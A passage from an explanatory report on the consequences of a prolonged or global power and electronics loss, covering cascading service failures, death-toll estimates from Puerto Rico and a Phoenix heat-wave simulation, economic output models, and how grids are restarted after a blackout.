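| Mobile phone masts | Batteries | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Police and fire service digital radio | Batteries | 2 hours |
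| Mains water | Tanks, some generators | Often less than a few hours |
| Livestock barns | Generators | About 24 hours |
| Main telephone exchanges | Generators | 8 hours to 4 days |
| Food warehouses | Generators | Seldom more than 2 days |
| Government data networks | Generators | 2 to 3 days |
| Data centres | Batteries, then generators | Minutes, then 1 to 3 days |
| Hospitals | Batteries, then generators | Minutes, then a few days |
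| Nuclear plant cooling | Generators, then batteries for instruments and valves | About a week, then 4 to 8 hours |

### The first hours

Anything that draws power straight from the grid stops at once. Lifts and electric trains halt with people inside. Traffic lights go dark, and accidents soon block junctions and tunnels. Card terminals and cash machines stop working, as do most petrol pumps, which use electric motors to lift fuel from underground tanks. Gas boilers shut off even if gas still flows, because their pumps and ignition need electricity.

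Mobile phones have their own batteries and can last for days, but they cannot make calls without a working mast. Petermann and colleagues expect callers to overload the masts within minutes, before the batteries run down. After that, people cannot call an ambulance. The emergency services also have trouble talking to each other, and modernisation has made this worse in Germany. The relay stations of its old analogue radio network had batteries that lasted four to eight hours, but those in the base stations of the new digital network last only two.

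Two real outages support this part of the timeline. In November 2005 heavy snow brought down power lines in the Münsterland, a region of north-western Germany. Of 591 residents who answered a survey, 88% had been unable to use a landline and 73% a mobile phone. In August 2003 a blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. About a third of the 9,700 computer networks researchers identified in the area lost their internet connection, 1,400 of them for more than 12 hours. Battery radios became the main source of news. Ontario's mobile companies restored normal service by the fourth day, but some used generators from outside the province.

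The water supply takes a little longer to fail. Electric pumps raise water from wells, push it through the treatment works and maintain pressure in the mains. When they stop, low-lying districts fed from a hilltop reservoir may still have water, while higher ones get none. Sewage also needs pumps wherever it has to go uphill, and many of those pumps have no generator, so it can spill out of the pipes. Treatment plants usually have generators, but once the fuel runs out, operators have to release untreated sewage into rivers.

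### The first three days

By the second day, what still runs depends largely on fuel. Private traffic drops quickly after the first 24 hours because drivers cannot fill up, and the same shortage affects ambulances, repair vans and generators.

Hospitals are among the best prepared for an outage. According to MEDICA's *Hospital backup power*, batteries take over instantly for a few minutes, and diesel generators start within seconds and run for days if there is fuel. But this backup does not power the whole hospital. After a large outage in southwestern Berlin, the German Hospital Association said that generators secure only a "basic supply for a limited time" (heise online, *Power outage in Berlin massively burdened the healthcare system*).

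A hospital generator supplying one megawatt burns roughly 260 litres of diesel an hour, or 6,200 litres a day, so a road tanker carrying 30,000 litres keeps it running for nearly five days. Such deliveries are easy to arrange for one hospital, but much harder for every hospital, waterworks and telephone exchange in a country at once when dispatchers cannot phone drivers.

Meanwhile, hospitals get more patients. Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies close, and some dialysis centres and care homes have to move people out within a day. Petermann and colleagues point out that a hospital that still has light, staff and medicines will attract everyone the rest of the health system has stopped serving, and may be overwhelmed. Hospitals normally make room by discharging patients, but in a blackout they could send home only those able to look after themselves.

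Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Large warehouses hold plenty of food, but much of it is frozen, and most food factories stop immediately, so shops can't replace what they sell. In the German scenario, the shelves are empty within a few days. Chickens and pigs kept by the thousand in sheds depend on fans, and they may die within the first few hours if no generator takes over.

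Banks' data centres and the links between them have good emergency power, so payments from one bank to another can continue for the whole outage. But customers may be unable to buy bread even when their bank has a perfect record of their savings, because card readers and cash machines no longer work. Petermann and colleagues call this loss of access the sector's Achilles heel and expect it to cause resentment and some fights. Many branches that open at first would close after several days.

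### The first two weeks

Germany's large oil reserves would probably be enough even for a long outage. Much of the petrol and diesel is in tanks above ground, so workers can fill a tanker by gravity. Deciding who gets the fuel and telling them would be harder. Officials would be allocating it across several states with few working phones and no shared overview of the situation, and Petermann and colleagues expect some deliveries to go to the wrong place or contain too little.

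Lack of water starts to make people ill. They cannot flush toilets, wash properly or clean their clothes. Germany had 5,200 emergency wells, about one for every 16,000 people. Fires become more likely as people cook and light their homes with open flames, and firefighters have less water to put them out.

Medical care breaks down towards the end of the first week. Stocks of insulin, blood and dialysis fluid run low, and deliveries from within the affected region have stopped. Insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, so a month's supply stays usable without a fridge. Patients with kidney failure usually survive a week or two without dialysis. Petermann and colleagues expect many deaths by then unless supplies and trained staff arrive from elsewhere. They conclude that even if Germany mobilised everything it had, it could only lessen the catastrophe.

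That conclusion may be a little too gloomy, since people improvise. A farmer can run a pump from a tractor, and a town can concentrate its generators on one clinic and one well. But the overall direction is hard to dispute, because each service that fails disrupts others. A hospital with fuel still needs water, which depends on waterworks staff being able to get to work, even if the waterworks has fuel.

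### The following months

The German scenario ends after about two weeks, and nobody has traced the following months in the same detail. Some of what would happen can be inferred from how the equipment works. A diesel engine running constantly needs an oil change every few hundred hours, so emergency generators would need new oil and filters within weeks. Waterworks would run out of chlorine and other treatment chemicals. Refineries need electricity to make diesel, so once stocks ran down, the remaining generators would depend on refineries that could power themselves.

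In the first days, people would die because a machine or an ambulance failed. Later, more of the deaths would come from dirty water, untreated chronic illness, cold and hunger. Whether people could be fed would depend on crops and food stocks, which is a separate question from whether shops could stay open.

#### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. The heat starts at about 7% of full power and falls to about 1% after an hour and half a percent after a day. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts. Pumps have to carry this heat away or the fuel will eventually melt.

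The pumps normally run on grid power. If the grid fails, diesel generators start, and US plants typically store enough fuel for about a week. If the diesels fail too, batteries keep instruments and valves working for some hours, and many plants have pumps that run on the reactor's own steam. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its generators. Fuel in one reactor began to melt within hours, and in two others over the next three days. Operators elsewhere have since bought portable pumps and generators. Pools that hold used fuel heat up more slowly, which usually gives staff days or weeks to add water.

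A plant can last much longer on diesel if deliveries continue. Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, the largest nuclear plant in Europe, had no outside power for about four weeks in autumn 2025 and ran on its generators. Its reactors had been shut down for a long time, so they needed far less cooling than reactors that had just stopped.

In a global power loss, around 400 reactors would need diesel for their backup generators at the same time. If each used 27,000 litres a day, the rate at which US stores would last about a week, they would need about 11 million litres a day in total. That is less than a thousandth of the oil the world normally burns each day. There would be enough diesel, and governments would have strong reason to supply these plants first. A meltdown would most likely result from failed deliveries or damaged generators.

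### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

The best evidence on a long outage comes from Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017 and cut off all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Just over half had power again by the end of December. The utility did not declare restoration complete until August 2018, almost eleven months after the storm.

The government at first counted 64 deaths, because it included only people whose death certificates blamed the hurricane. That count left out, for example, a patient who died in November because a breathing machine had no power. Researchers therefore estimated excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the storm.

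A team led from Harvard visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. It compared the death rate up to the end of December with the official rate for the same months of 2016, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths. Because the survey found only a few dozen deaths, the estimate had a wide range of uncertainty, from 793 to 8,498. The households had gone without electricity for 84 days on average, and without mobile coverage for 41. They attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

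Researchers at George Washington University used the death register instead, comparing it with a statistical model of how many people of each age and sex would normally have died between September and February. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted that figure. The model accounted for people who had left the island, because a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Without this adjustment, the estimate would have been less than half as large. Two demographers who compared registered deaths up to December with those of earlier years estimated 1,139 excess deaths.

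The figure of 2,975 seems the most reliable because it is based on death records and accounts for migration. It is about 0.09% of the population, which would be roughly 7 million people at world scale.

A global outage could be far worse than Puerto Rico's. The island got line crews, generators, fuel, food and medicine from the mainland United States, and well over 100,000 people moved there. In a global outage, nobody could send such help, and people would have nowhere with power to move to.

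In other ways Puerto Rico was a harsher case than a power loss alone. The hurricane destroyed homes, roads and phone masts as well as power lines, and some of the dead would have died even if the power had stayed on. The utility was bankrupt and had neglected its equipment for years. A grid that shut down with its lines intact might come back in days. The island's population is also older than the world's, so the same conditions would kill a larger share of people there.

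### A blackout during a heat wave in Phoenix

Heat could kill many people within days. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulates a citywide blackout during a five-day heat wave in three US cities. The simulation for Phoenix, Arizona, uses the weather of July 2006, when temperatures ranged from 32°C at night to 45°C in the afternoon. The whole city has no power for 48 hours, then homes get it back over the next 72 hours, starting with those closest to a substation. The 120-hour total is about the median length of recent US blackouts that affected at least a million customers.

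The researchers first modelled the temperature outdoors and inside different kinds of home. They placed a simulated resident in each home, with an age, sex and income drawn from census data, and assumed that everyone stayed at home during the blackout and opened the windows whenever that helped. Existing statistics relate deaths to the temperature at a city's airport, so the researchers converted the heat each person felt into an equivalent airport temperature and used it to estimate that person's risk of death.

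| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Average temperature people felt, power on | Power off | Heat deaths, power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 25.9°C | 28.1°C | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 53% | 25.3°C | 26.9°C | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 99% | 26.3°C | 32.7°C | 19 | About 13,250 |

The deaths in Phoenix come to 0.9% of the city's 1.4 million people. Stone and colleagues describe the rise as about 700%, but their own figures go from 1.3 to 917 deaths per 100,000, which is about a 700-fold increase.

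The toll is high partly because Phoenix is about 10°C hotter than the other two cities, its nights stay hot, and nearly everyone relies on air conditioning. The statistics account for the rest. In the records the researchers used, deaths in Phoenix were 21% higher on days averaging 40.6°C than on days averaging 33.3°C. If about 7 in 1,000 residents die in a normal year, the city has about 140 deaths in five days, so 13,250 would be almost a hundredfold rise.

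The conversion to airport temperatures probably explains most of this leap. Where almost every home has air conditioning, the temperature people feel barely changes with the temperature outside. The equation therefore converts a 6°C rise indoors into a much larger rise outdoors, well beyond any recorded weather. A blackout in such heat would clearly be deadly, but the figure of 13,250 is close to a guess.

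As one check, Stone and colleagues cite the 130 heat deaths in 2021 among roughly 8,200 homeless people in the Phoenix area, or 1.6%. This shows that heat can kill on this scale among people without cooling. But the deaths happened over a whole summer, and homeless people may have been in worse health than the general population.

The simulation also leaves out anything people might do to save themselves, such as driving to a cooler town, and anything the government might do, such as opening cooling centres with generators. These omissions could make its death toll too high. The toll could also be too low, because the simulation uses death rates from times when hospitals had power, and it predicts more than 800,000 emergency visits in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds. In a global outage, the cooler town would have no power either, though it would still be cooler. Only part of the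 world would be having a heat wave when the power failed.

### Do people turn on each other?

A blackout doesn't always lead to immediate disorder, and what a place was like beforehand seems to matter more than the darkness. In July 1977, when New York was close to bankruptcy and had high unemployment, a blackout of about 25 hours led to looting or damage at more than 1,600 shops, over 1,000 fires and nearly 3,800 arrests. In August 2003 the city lost power for about as long, and police made fewer arrests than on an ordinary day. In March 2019, after years of shortages and economic collapse in Venezuela, a blackout there lasted for days and looters hit around 500 businesses in the city of Maracaibo.

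Petermann and colleagues likewise expect some people to become reckless or violent and others to become more helpful than usual. They note that researchers have hardly studied how the public behaves in a long emergency, and they consider common assumptions about panic and apathy largely questionable. In prisons, they write, guards with little chance of police support would have to keep inmates in their cells around the clock, with poor food and hygiene. The generators would probably have enough fuel for a few days, after which the authorities would have to consider moving the prisoners.

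None of these cases can settle what would happen in a global outage. The blackouts were short, and people had good reason to think the power would come back. People in Puerto Rico waited months for power, but food kept arriving. Order would be much harder to keep if people became hungry and believed no help was coming.

### What official plans assume

In December 2018, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, concluded that an outage lasting weeks to months would overwhelm existing plans. It wanted households to be able to manage on their own for 14 days. The National Governors Association (2024) lists a duration of several weeks among the features that distinguish a prolonged outage from a merely severe one, but adds that each US state defines such an event differently.

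European governments have generally planned for less. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. In a risk analysis published that January, the German government described the country's grid as "one of the safest and most stable in the world" (Euronews, 2025). That is fair to the grid's record, but the record is little guide to how people would cope if the grid failed for weeks.

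Three days of supplies make sense if help is coming from elsewhere. They would get a household through the period when phones, water and shops fail, and would run out about when hospitals began to run short of fuel. In a global outage, the household would then have to manage without outside help.

### If the devices are destroyed too

If electronics were lost too, the failures in the timeline above could happen almost immediately. That timeline depends on batteries and generators taking over when the grid fails. But a modern generator has an electronic controller that starts it, holds its speed and regulates its voltage, and if the controller is dead, the generator won't run even with a full tank of diesel. Even with a working generator, a waterworks might be unable to run its pumps because the drives that control them had failed. Some things would still work, such as gravity-fed water from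 a reservoir and old diesel engines with mechanical fuel pumps.

How many devices would fail is uncertain, even under a strong nuclear pulse. The EMP Commission exposed 37 cars and 18 trucks to a simulated pulse, and most kept working with minor faults or none. A few engines stopped, and nearly all of those restarted, though one truck had to be towed to a garage. But the testers raised the field only until something went wrong, to avoid ruining the vehicles. None of the vehicles was newer than the early 2000s, and cars now have far more electronics.

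Partial damage could still stop a service. A town that lost one in ten of its devices might lose its water supply even though most of its cars still worked, if the failures included the controllers at the pumping station. Engineers would also have to find the faults, perhaps with damaged test equipment, before they could repair anything.

A power loss and an electronics loss differ most when the power returns. After a power loss, most pumps, phones and card readers work again within hours or days, although staff may have to restart them in the right order and flush the water pipes. If the electronics are damaged, the same equipment stays out of service until someone repairs or replaces it. That is why Ukraine's utilities went months without normal remote control after the 2015 cyberattack. If the damage were worldwide, every utility would need the same spare parts, and the factories that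 make them would also need repairs.

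## How much would output fall without electricity or computing?

Electricity sales in the United States come to about 4% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. A complete loss of power must reduce output by many times that share, because water, fuel, payments and hospitals all fail within days of a long blackout. The size of the loss depends mainly on how easily people can do without electricity.

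### Why a sector's sales are a poor guide

The 4% figure comes from stretching a sound result, Hulten's theorem, too far. The economist Charles Hulten published it in 1978, and Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains it with the example of oil. Suppose oil producers become 1% less efficient, so that the same workers and equipment yield 1% less oil. Total output then falls by 1% times the producers' sales as a share of GDP. If those sales are 2% of GDP, the loss is 0.02%. In symbols:

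d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of sector i, and λᵢ is that sector's sales divided by GDP.

The theorem assumes perfect competition, in which customers buy electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs. The price therefore equals the value of the least important use. In a small shortage, people give up low-value uses, such as lighting a shop sign at midnight. A large shortage also stops water pumps and operating theatres, which are worth far more to people than what they normally pay for the power.

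*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) uses the supermarket chain Walmart, whose sales are also roughly 4% of US GDP, to illustrate the problem. Hulten's theorem implies that a given loss of productivity at Walmart would do as much harm as the same loss in electricity production. But if Walmart closed, its customers could go to other shops. Other firms in a sector can usually replace one that fails, such as a single power company, but other sectors usually cannot replace a whole sector, as they would have to if every grid failed.

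Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem to large shocks by allowing the sales share to change as the shock grows. When buyers cannot easily replace something, a shortage raises its price by a larger proportion than the quantity falls. Buyers then spend more of their income on it, so each further cut reduces output by more than the one before. Bad shocks therefore do more harm than Hulten's theorem predicts and good ones bring less benefit, which means that output would fall far more if the electricity supply halved than it would rise if the supply doubled.

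Baqaee and Farhi tested this on the oil crises of the 1970s. World oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so by 1980 a further cut of the same size would have done about four times as much damage. Their correction in effect replaces the original 2% with the average of the shares before and after the shock, about 5%. This raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%, which is still small because most of the oil kept flowing.

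### A worked example

A simple formula shows what happens when the cut is much deeper. It treats the economy as having two inputs, electricity (E) and everything else (X):

Y = (a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs and output (Y) equal 1 before the outage. Electricity's normal share of spending, a, is 0.04 here. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = E^0.04 as long as X stays at 1. At σ = 0, the economy needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so output falls as far as the scarcer input does.

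When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If electricity then halves, output falls to 1 ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.5 + 0.96) = 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.962 of its original level, a loss of 3.8%. The table gives the losses for other cases.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Electricity cut by 10% | Cut by 50% | Cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 29% | 86% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

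For a 10% cut in electricity, Hulten's theorem gives a 0.4% fall in output, which is about right in the first two rows and close in the third. For a 90% cut, it gives 3.6%, while the formula gives 9% to 90%. Electricity's sales share is 4% in every row, so the differences between rows are due entirely to σ.

The formula also implies that if the electricity supply halved, electricity's share of spending would stay at 4% with σ = 1 and rise to about 8% with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.1 it would reach 96%, because buyers would spend almost all their money on the remaining power. Governments would presumably ration electricity long before that.

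The formula fails when there is no electricity at all. For any σ of 1 or less, it predicts zero output, yet people farmed, built and traded for thousands of years without electricity. It also assumes that the remaining power can go wherever it is most useful, but a damaged grid may be unable to send it there. If half the regions of a country lost all their power and the others kept all of theirs, the national supply would fall by half, and output could fall by nearly half too, even if a modest shortage spread evenly would have done little harm.

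### How easily could people do without electricity?

In the first weeks, σ is close to zero for most firms because they cannot yet replace their equipment. An electric pump cannot run on diesel, and a warehouse that tracks its stock by computer may have no other record of what is on the shelves. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) describes a Japanese simulation of the extreme case, in which factories without power are assumed to shut down. The simulated blackout cost 2.7 trillion yen, about 0.5% of Japan's annual output.

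σ rises over time as people adapt. A waterworks can connect a diesel engine to its pump, and a shop can take cash and write receipts by hand. Officials can direct the available power to hospitals and food factories before offices. Over years, people can replace equipment and train workers to use other methods.

However, stocks run down at the same time. A factory with a working generator and two weeks of raw materials may run fairly well at first, then stop because its supplier has no power. Output could therefore keep falling for a while even as people got better at coping.

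The pandemic let economists test how rigid production is over a few months. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models the British economy as 55 industries that buy from one another and hold stocks of their inputs. If production required every input in fixed proportions, a fall in restaurant trade would sharply reduce steel production, because steel companies have canteens and entertain clients. But if all inputs could replace one another, as in the usual versions of the formula above, a steelworks could replace some of its iron with restaurant meals.

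To avoid both mistakes, Pichler and colleagues asked 30 industry analysts which inputs an industry could do without for two months. In the model, a steelworks stops without iron or energy but carries on without restaurants or management consultants. In May 2020 they predicted that British GDP would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter than at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast 30%, and the median of other forecasts was 16.6%.

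The match for the whole economy is impressive, but errors for individual industries were larger, averaging about 12 percentage points in the revised model. Pichler and colleagues also found that a model with severe shocks and less rigidity could do about as well as one with milder shocks and more rigidity, so the match doesn't prove that they measured rigidity correctly. When they combined severe shocks with fixed recipes for every input, the simulated economy collapsed almost completely.

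Electricity would be an essential input for nearly every industry, and firms can store very little of it, so even this less strict kind of model would give an estimate close to the bottom row of the table for the first few weeks of a complete blackout.

Planned shortages do much less harm. In early 1974, when coal was running short, the British government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week for about two months. GDP fell by 2–3% that quarter. Firms knew which days they would have power, so they moved the work that needed it to those days and did some of the rest by candlelight. The limit also didn't apply to homes and essential services, so total electricity use fell by much less than two fifths.

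Trade can soften an energy shortage too. Russia had supplied over half of Germany's gas imports, and most of that supply stopped during 2022, yet the German economy grew that year. Companies used less gas, switched fuels, bought gas elsewhere, or imported products such as ammonia instead of making them. If every country lost power at once, these imports would mostly be unavailable, so σ is probably lower for the world than for one country.

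### The growing importance of computing

The effect of losing computing is harder to estimate because computers are used throughout the economy. In *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, Gosselin (2025) estimated how easily each American industry can replace its inputs, and how this has changed over time. Gosselin calculated that if productivity in data processing and internet services fell by half, GDP would fall by 3.9% in a recent economy, compared with 1.4% in the economy of 1997.

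The sector covers companies that sell services such as data processing and web hosting. It doesn't include the computers that a bank or a waterworks runs for itself, or the chips that other sectors make for equipment such as pump controllers. Halving the sector's productivity is also much milder than losing the whole sector. So 3.9% is a lower bound on the output that would be lost without any computing, and the actual loss would probably be much larger. The increase since 1997 is better evidence that the US economy has become more vulnerable than it is of the size of the loss.

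The losses in output from a lack of electricity and a lack of computing overlap, because a computer without power produces nothing. Destroying computers during a blackout hardly reduces output any further at the time, and the extra loss comes only once the power is back. In the fixed-recipe case, cutting either input by 90% reduces output by 90%, and so does cutting both by 90%.

### What past destruction did to output

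Wars and disasters provide evidence of how output falls when equipment is destroyed. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) compares the loss of infrastructure with the fall in output in seven historical disruptions. These range from hurricanes to the Second World War, according to *End time economics*, an essay by one of the co-authors. The paper summarises the pattern with a power law, in which the fall in output is proportional to the share of infrastructure lost, raised to a fixed power.

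A straight line would not describe how production falls as industrial capacity is destroyed. Jehn and colleagues report that the war destroyed around 30% of Japan's industrial capacity and that production fell by around 80%, or about 2.7 percentage points for each point of capacity lost. At that ratio, losing 38% of capacity would eliminate more than 100% of production, so the curve has to flatten as destruction increases.

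Output can fall further than capacity because factories depend on each other. A bomb that destroys the only plant making ball bearings also idles the undamaged factories that use them. But Japan's figures overstate this effect. Allied forces had sunk most of the country's merchant ships, so intact factories lacked imported oil, coal and ore. Air raids had also driven millions of workers out of the cities. These problems contributed to the 80% fall in output but are not counted in the 30% loss of capacity. Japan later recovered strongly, but it had help from a world economy that was still working.

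Blouin and colleagues used their curve to estimate the industrial effects of two nuclear wars. In the first, India and Pakistan each strike the other's cities with 85 warheads of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. India's industrial output falls by about 5% and Pakistan's by about 22%. In the second, Russia strikes the United States with 2,030 much larger warheads, and the researchers assume similar damage in Russia. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide.

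The United States and Russia account for somewhat under a fifth of the world's manufacturing. A 58% loss there would cut the world total by about 11%, so roughly half of the global fall must come from disrupted trade. Blouin and colleagues expect that high-altitude pulses, a financial crisis or attacks on other NATO countries would make the loss substantially larger.

Seven cases are very few for a curve that has to cover everything from a hurricane to a nuclear war, especially since people in most past disasters could get supplies from outside. The curve also describes physical destruction, so it suits an electronics loss better than a power loss, which leaves factories intact. Even for an electronics loss it fits only loosely, because a pulse could ruin a factory's controllers but leave its walls, furnaces and machine tools untouched.

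### Published estimates for storms and blackouts

Most published cost estimates concern solar storms, and all of those in the table assume that much of the world keeps its power.

*How severe space weather can disrupt global supply chains* (Schulte in den Bäumen, Moran and colleagues, 2014) models trade among 187 countries to trace how losses spread. It also reports earlier figures that Lloyd's published in 2013. StrategicRisk, a trade magazine, gives the results of the Helios Solar Storm Scenario by Oughton and others, which focuses on the United States. The figures for the more recent Lloyd's scenario come from Insurance Business' *Solar storm could result in US$17 billion global economic loss*. The headline's $17 billion is presumably the loss multiplied by its small probability, since the scenario's losses run to trillions.

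| Estimate | Event | Loss | Share of world GDP | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Five-month blackout after an 1859-sized storm | $0.5–2.6 trillion | Not given | Losses that spread through world trade |
| Helios scenario | Storm over the United States | $0.5–2.7 trillion | 0.7–3.9% | Direct damage in other countries |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues | 1989-sized storm over a major industrial region | $2.4–3.4 trillion in a year | 3.9–5.6% | Adaptation during that year |
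| Lloyd's, recent scenario | Extreme storm at three levels of severity | $1.2–9.1 trillion over five years | 0.2–1.4% | A blackout of the whole world |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The recent Lloyd's scenario expresses its loss as a share of five years of world output, which makes the percentage look small. Its most severe case, $9.1 trillion, is larger in dollars than any other estimate in the table. Lloyd's based it partly on expert judgement and included recovery costs and indirect effects such as disrupted supply chains and workers who cannot travel.

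Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues reached a high figure for a storm weaker than the one in 1859 because they assumed its effects would last a year. Québec's 1989 blackout lasted about nine hours, but they justified the longer period by the time it can take to replace large transformers. They also placed each simulated storm where it would do the most economic damage, and assumed that most industries, except those that use very little electricity, could not change their production methods within the year. About half of the loss fell on countries outside the storm zone.

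Their results also depend on the earlier ones. They assumed that the hardest-hit places would lose 10% of their electricity, a figure they chose because it produced damage similar to previous estimates. The agreement between their direct costs and the Lloyd's figures is therefore not evidence that either is correct. Their new contribution is the calculation of how losses spread through trade.

Jehn and colleagues cite Schulte in den Bäumen's 2014 paper for the estimate that a geomagnetic storm could destroy 10–15% of the world economy. The paper's main result is much lower, at 3.9–5.6% for a storm the size of the one in 1989. A loss of 10–15% would require a larger storm. "Destroy" is also too strong, because the model measures the drop in a year's output of goods and services, and most factories would survive.

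The Helios scenario shows another limit of this kind of model. Its direct cost to the United States ranges from $217 billion to $1.2 trillion, and the total cost to the world is about 2.2 times the direct cost at every level of severity. Baqaee and Farhi's work suggests that this multiple should rise as the shock grows, because buyers run out of substitutes. A constant multiple may be reasonable for a moderate storm but is probably too low for an extreme one.

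#### From a regional storm to a complete blackout

Two of these sources also estimate what a complete blackout would cost the United States each day. In 2013, Lloyd's put the cost of losing the North American grid at about $30 billion, and Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues calculated direct losses of about $25 billion. The US economy then produced roughly $43 billion a day, so these figures imply that output would fall by about 60–70%. In the two-input formula, a 90% cut in electricity produces a fall of that size when σ is about 0.3.

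Some of the remaining output would exist mainly in the accounts. GDP includes the value of living in a home, for example, and statisticians would still count much of that value even if the home had no lighting or running water.

The daily cost can also be used to estimate the effect of a scattered blackout. If 1% of a region's people lost all power and their output fell by 65%, the region would lose about 0.65% of its output, before any effects on suppliers and customers. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of only 0.04% for a 1% cut in electricity. The loss from an outage can therefore be much larger than electricity's share of sales suggests, but still small relative to the whole economy.

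Multiplying the daily cost by 365, as Lloyd's did, gives more than $10 trillion a year, but this assumes that day 300 is as bad as day 1. People would have adapted by then, which would reduce the loss, but many businesses would have closed for good. Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1% of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by about 0.3% and stayed higher for years. A blackout that bankrupted a tenth of all suppliers could leave costs several per cent higher even after full power returned.

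None of these estimates covers the loss of every grid at once. If the American figure applied everywhere, world output would fall to about a third of normal. The fall could be larger because the United States in these calculations can still buy fuel and equipment from countries with power, which nobody could do in a global outage. It could be smaller because around 700 million people already live without electricity, and farmers who work by hand with saved seed would lose much less of their output than an American factory would. These farmers produce only a small part of world GDP, but they grow much of the food their families eat.

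## How is a dead grid restarted, and what could prevent it?

Most large power stations need electricity before they can make any. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control computers before its turbine turns, and it normally takes that power from the grid. When the whole grid is dead, operators must begin with the few stations that can start without it. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, calls these stations blackstart resources, and restarting the grid this way is called a black start.

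Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, takes hours or days if nothing is broken. But parts of the grid could stay down for a year or more if the largest transformers are destroyed and have to be replaced.

### From one generator to a whole grid

Operators first find out what still works. They also open circuit breakers across the network so that the first generator does not have to supply millions of customers as soon as it is connected. Batteries in each substation power the breakers, protective relays and communications, usually for several hours. If the restart takes longer than that, someone has to bring a generator or work the breakers by hand, which delays it further.

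The first generator to restart is often in a hydroelectric dam, because the energy is already stored as water and a battery or small diesel engine can open the gates and magnetise the generator's rotor. A large grid battery can also restart a grid if its inverter, the device that turns direct current into alternating current, can set its own frequency. Most solar and wind farms can't, because their inverters can only follow an existing frequency.

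Operators then connect a line towards a larger power station. A high-voltage line with no load produces reactive power, which raises the voltage at the far end. At 400,000 volts, each kilometre produces roughly 0.6 megavars (the unit of reactive power), so a 200-kilometre line produces about 120. If that is more than a small hydro plant can absorb, the voltage climbs until protective equipment disconnects the line. Switching on a transformer can also briefly saturate its core, as in a solar storm, so that the transformer draws several times its normal current. Operators therefore prefer short routes with few transformers, and raise the voltage gradually where they can.

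The larger station might use 5% of its output to run itself, or 25 megawatts for a 500-megawatt plant, and its biggest motors draw several times their running current as they start. Starting the station also takes time, even with a working grid to supply it. Minutes before the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator asked gas plants how soon they could start, and the answers ranged from an hour and a half to two and a half hours, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

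Once a station is running, operators connect customers in blocks. If a block is too large, the generators slow down and disconnect. A typical turbine governor goes from zero to full output as the frequency falls by 5%, which is 2.5 hertz on a 50-hertz grid. After the turbines have responded, the frequency has therefore fallen by about:

Fall in hertz = 2.5 × (demand added ÷ generating capacity running)

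With 100 megawatts of generating capacity running, adding 5 megawatts of load lowers the frequency by 0.125 hertz, which operators can easily correct. Adding 50 megawatts lowers it by 1.25 hertz, and the initial dip is even deeper because the water and steam driving the turbines take seconds to respond. With 1,000 megawatts running, adding 50 megawatts lowers the frequency by only 0.125 hertz, so operators can add larger blocks of load as the restart proceeds.

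Operators can't be sure how much power a block of customers will draw when they reconnect it. After hours without power, every fridge and heater in a street switches on at once, and the street may draw twice as much as usual. Rooftop solar panels reconnect by themselves and can suddenly push more power into a small grid than it can use.

By this stage the grid consists of several separate areas of supply, called islands. Two islands can be joined only when their voltages are equal and their currents alternate in step. If one runs at 50 hertz and the other at 50.1, they come into step once every ten seconds, and the operator or an automatic device has to close the breaker between them at that moment. Closing it at the wrong time can damage generators or black out both islands. Once joined, the combined grid is steadier because any new block is a smaller share of the total.

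### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout is the best recent test of this procedure. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that an expert panel traced it to high voltage, which had never before blacked out a European grid.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators had calmed two episodes of power swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines. This left the lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when some of them cut their output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a protective system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Other plants then disconnected, each raising the voltage further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the loss at more than 2,500 megawatts in about 78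 seconds.

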